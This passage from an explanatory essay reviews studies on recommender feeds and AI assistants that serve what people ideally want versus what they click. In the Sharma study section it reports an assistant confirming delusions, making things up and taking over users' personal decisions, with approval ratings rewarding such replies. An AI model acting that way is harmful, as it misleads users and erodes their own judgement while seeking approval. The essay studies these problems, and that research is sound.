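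The researchers used these answers to train two models for each of ten articles. One predicted how much a person would actually want to read the article, and the other predicted how much she would ideally want to. Both used only her "now" and "later" ratings of the other 42 posts. Another 6,488 people then rated those 42 posts, without saying what they would ideally want, and the system recommended one of the ten articles to each of them. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one they would ideally most want to read, and some got one at random.

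The two predictions often agreed, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For example, the ideal version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual version a story about a paternity scandal. The figures below are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
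| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but thought they had gained more from them. A company would choose the ideal version over the actual one if it asked people afterwards whether they were better off, but not if it judged its recommendations by clicks.

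The experiment also gives some evidence that a model can learn a second-order desire from data. The system had to assume that new users had the same ideals as earlier users who gave similar ratings, and this worked moderately well. In tests on the original 898 people, the article a model ranked first was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for guessing.

But much of that success didn't depend on personalisation. Giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65 out of 100 on the ideal scale, compared with 68 for the personalised choice. For actual preferences, personalising raised the score from 52 to 59. People seem to have agreed more about what they would ideally read than about what they wanted to read. This could mean that they share ideals, or that they all know which articles sound respectable.

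Like the students who wanted to like exercise more, participants in the experiment also mainly wanted to gain desires. Among the original participants for whom the two models chose different articles, the article chosen for its actual appeal had an average actual rating of 57 and an ideal rating of 50. The article chosen for its ideal appeal had an actual rating of 52 and an ideal rating of 65. On average, people wished they were a good deal keener on articles like the finance tips and only slightly less keen on ones like the scandal. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when a system discounts a desire that someone wants to lose.

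### What "better off" might mean

Khambatta and colleagues required everyone to read the recommended article, including people who had declined it. This was a sensible way to compare reactions, since otherwise only the keenest readers would have rated each article. They found that the benefits of the ideal recommendation didn't depend on whether a person had chosen it. But on a real feed, people can scroll past the finance tips, and those who do won't benefit from them.

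The choice was also unusual because people who declined the recommendation expected to read a random article from the set of ten, rather than nothing. So 60% of those who received an ideal recommendation preferred a random article. Even more might have declined if they could have closed the page.

The "better off" ratings are harder to interpret. Before reading, people with an ideal recommendation expected 0.69 points more benefit than people with an actual one, and after reading the difference was 0.71. They may have forecast the benefit accurately. Or they may have judged from the headline that sensible people read about personal finance, and repeated that judgement when rating what they would "ideally" read, what would make them "better off" and what was "time well spent". Even the ideal articles scored just under the middle of the scale, so the typical reader wasn't claiming a large benefit.

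The questions about money and future use are less open to this objection, because a person can admire an article and still not want more like it. The ideal version did only slightly better on both. The difference in what people said they would pay was 35 cents a month, nobody had to pay it, and almost half the participants in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

Researchers could learn more by contacting the readers a month later to see whether any had changed how they handled their money. They could also run the system for weeks, since someone who feels better off after one article on pensions may feel differently after the twentieth. The ten articles in the experiment were also favourable ones, because Khambatta and colleagues had picked them for the large gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings.

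### Changing the feeds people really use

Most later experiments on working social media feeds have not tested feeds built around what each user ideally wants. In a two-month field test that Northwestern University (2026) describes, researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is some evidence that users won't abandon a feed that stops maximizing engagement. But the researchers chose the goal, and the feed treated users who relished the arguments the same as those who were sick of them.

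*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ranking algorithms by using a browser extension to reorder posts in people's own Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Researchers had again set the aims. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The comparison group also installed it, though it left their feeds unchanged, so the dropout doesn't show that people disliked the new rankings. But with dropout this high, a study may have few people left by the time it can measure lasting effects, and those who stay may be the ones who like the change.

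*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) tested an approach that came closer to each person's own wishes. In a large field experiment on Facebook, a simple interface prompted people to choose which news pages to follow. The pages they followed became less partisan, and this change lasted. The pages also moved closer to what people said they wanted, and the intervention affected what news they consumed elsewhere.

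People made this choice themselves, at a moment when they were thinking about it, so no algorithm had to work out their ideals. The choice also didn't change their desires. A man who unfollows a page full of outrage may still enjoy outrage, but he no longer sees the page while he is waiting for a bus.

Other projects have asked users to describe the feed they want and then built it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose values, and the researchers reordered posts from their Twitter feeds to match. The new order was unrelated to the engagement algorithm's order and gave more prominence to posts about other people's welfare. The platform may have been ignoring what its users care about, or people may choose generous values when they fill in a form for a researcher.

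It would help to know whether people keep the feeds they design. *Alexandria* (2025) let 257 X users adjust the values behind their own feeds and see the results at once, but only for ten minutes. People can probably hold to their ideals for ten minutes fairly easily. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to find people whose behaviour departs from their ideals. Young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, and they also divided coins among types of content to show what they wanted in their feeds. The researchers counted it as a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or none. (A person might, of course, open a dubious story just to see how bad it is.)

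How a system asks people what they want also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group described what they wanted in an interview and another filled in a structured form. After the interview, 48% preferred the feed built from their answers, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. After the form, 33% preferred their own feed and 28% preferred the baseline. An interview may draw out wishes that a form doesn't cover. But because 29% of those interviewed still preferred the baseline, a system should let people go back to it.

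### Advice that people liked and later regretted

AI assistants raise the same problem. Developers commonly collect ratings of an assistant's replies and use them to train a separate preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people approve of replies they would object to on reflection, this process can teach the assistant to produce more such replies.

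In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such replies in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. For example, a conversation had the potential to distort someone's actions if she left important personal decisions to Claude.

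Another Claude model classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale over 95% of the time. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

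Some people asked Claude what to write to a partner or someone they were dating, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few returned to the same conversation to say they regretted sending the message, or that it hadn't sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell Claude.

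To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got higher approval than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

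A thumbs up therefore records approval at one moment, usually before the consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 people approve when Claude writes a break-up message for them, and 70 out of 100 approve when it helps them work out what they want to say. If, the next day, 15 of the 80 regret sending the message and nobody in the other group changes their mind, 65 people still approve of the first kind of help and 70 of the second. The ratings would still be 80 and 70, so training on them would favour writing the message for people, even though fewer of them endorse that a day later.

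The real data can't show how often this happens, because users choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Developers also train on more than users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over. Using this model to pick the best of up to 32 replies neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones much.

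Sharma and colleagues accept that people may simply want to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to let others lead. But in the test of the preference model, a direct answer to a user who asked the AI to make a value judgement for them generally counted as disempowering, while refusing, asking for consent or turning the question back to the user's own values did not. A friend who hears about a quarrel and says "you should apologise" would fail that test, but many people would prefer that friend to one who asks how they feel about apologising.

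Suppose a man has Claude write every message to his sister. He may be delighted, having dreaded those messages for years. He may wish he could write them himself, and feel a little worse each time he asks. Or he may have no view about it. He could give Claude's response the same rating at the time in all three cases, just as Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug. Later regret would help to identify the second case, but regret about one clumsy message doesn't show that he wants to be rid of his desire for help.

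### Asking people to reflect first

If quick ratings mislead, developers could ask people to think before they answer. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that uses conversation to encourage this reflection. Participants watched a simulated character gather apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. A language model then guessed what each participant had focused on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things that might matter. Participants said whether they agreed and could revise their definition of respect.

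The system then asked about the scene it was least sure of. If it gives a scene a probability p₁ of being respectful and p₀ of being disrespectful, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

A scene with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second.

For the 21 participants in the orchard study, the resulting model matched their own judgements 68% of the time, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes. A version that collected explanations without the reflective conversation matched them 59% of the time. When nine other people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, the figures were 65% with the reflective conversation and 53% without it. Collecting more judgements worked better still in the car study, where a small neural network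 trained on 30 answers from each person reached 79%. The same approach reached only 59% in the orchard study, perhaps because people's ideas of respect were harder to learn. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features.

Blair and colleagues had participants judge the test scenes after talking to the system, and several told interviewers that its suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. That may be good reflection, as when a friend points out something we had missed, but a system that persuaded people to adopt its own definition would also score well. In a fairer test, participants would judge some scenes beforehand and again a few weeks later, to check whether the new definition lasted.

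A different approach is to show people what a system has inferred about them and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people chose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. The system described their choices using ten qualities for each topic, such as emotional depth or suspense for films. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred, for instance that they loved suspense. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale.

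For moral dilemmas, the system's predictions were 4.5 percentage points more accurate when people kept or removed its inferences, and 2.3 points more accurate when they adjusted the strength of those inferences. For films, adjusting the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences added nothing. The film-watchers who kept or removed inferences still clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections.

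People may just like a profile they have helped to write, or they may have been describing the film-watcher they would like to be. A man who deletes "loves action" and keeps "loves historical authenticity" may still choose car chases when asked, as in the study, which film he would rather watch right now. If so, the corrected profile would predict his choices poorly but be a better guide to what he wishes he wanted. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't ask about ideal tastes, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A learner that dropped every correction that failed to improve its predictions would discard both kinds of correction.

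People can also be wrong about why they want something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Participants tended to choose the email that would take more effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference overall. Yet when asked to rank what mattered to them, they put urgency first on average.

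A system that weighted the emails by these stated priorities predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% when every factor had equal weight and 61.3% when the weights were based on people's choices. Lai and colleagues suggest that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work, and that urgent emails are easier to remember.

The phrase "complete preference inversion" in their summary overstates the finding. On a scale from 1 (most important) to 4, participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. But the stated-priorities system weighted urgency at 40% and effort at 30%, which exaggerated the mistake it was meant to test. The choice-based weights also had the advantage of coming from the participants' own comparisons.

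Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any system that asks people to list their priorities in a settings menu. It applies less to a plain statement that someone would rather not have a desire. A woman may wrongly blame boredom for her scrolling at night, when the real cause is a row with her sister, and still be right that she wishes she didn't want to scroll. A system that offers her something more interesting to watch would be acting on her mistaken explanation and ignoring her wish.

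### What developers have written down

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes how the assistant should behave, allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. A programmer who asks for a working function usually doesn't want a lesson in how to write one, and would say so if asked. The man who has Claude write to his sister might not endorse relying on it for that.

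This standard doesn't treat all dependence as bad, or a person's continued use of the assistant as proof that she approves of it. But it concerns how people use an assistant, and a person can endorse the use without endorsing the desire behind it. The man might think it best, on reflection, to let Claude write the messages because otherwise his sister would hear nothing from him, and still wish he didn't want the help.

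OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers often use such texts to generate training examples, while ratings from people remain central. An assistant may therefore learn from the document to encourage only reliance that people would endorse, but learn from the ratings that people like having it take over. Readers can't tell from the document alone which lesson had more effect.

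In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to training AI on either preferences or written principles. They argue that preferences mix a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and provide no way to tell them apart. Written principles, they say, leave an AI model to interpret words such as "wellbeing" without a settled account of what a value is. They want systems to use "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and how their values fit together. If someone asked about health, an assistant might then learn that she means vitality and joy, and stop optimising for the longest possible life.

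A record of that kind could help the woman who scrolls. If it showed that she opens the app to feel close to her friends, a system could detect that two hours of strangers' videos don't help with that. But it would probably help little with the gay man who wants to lose his attraction. Edelman and colleagues would separate values from other signals partly by what most people would recognise as legitimate, and most people would recognise both his faith and his wish for a partner. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

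In the meantime, an assistant can ask people what they would endorse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, and that developers train on longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. After a month of writing the man's messages to his sister, Claude could ask whether he would like to carry on or start writing more of them himself. It should make clear that either answer is fine. If Claude always hints that he ought to do his own writing, he may say he wants to learn only because he thinks that is the expected answer.
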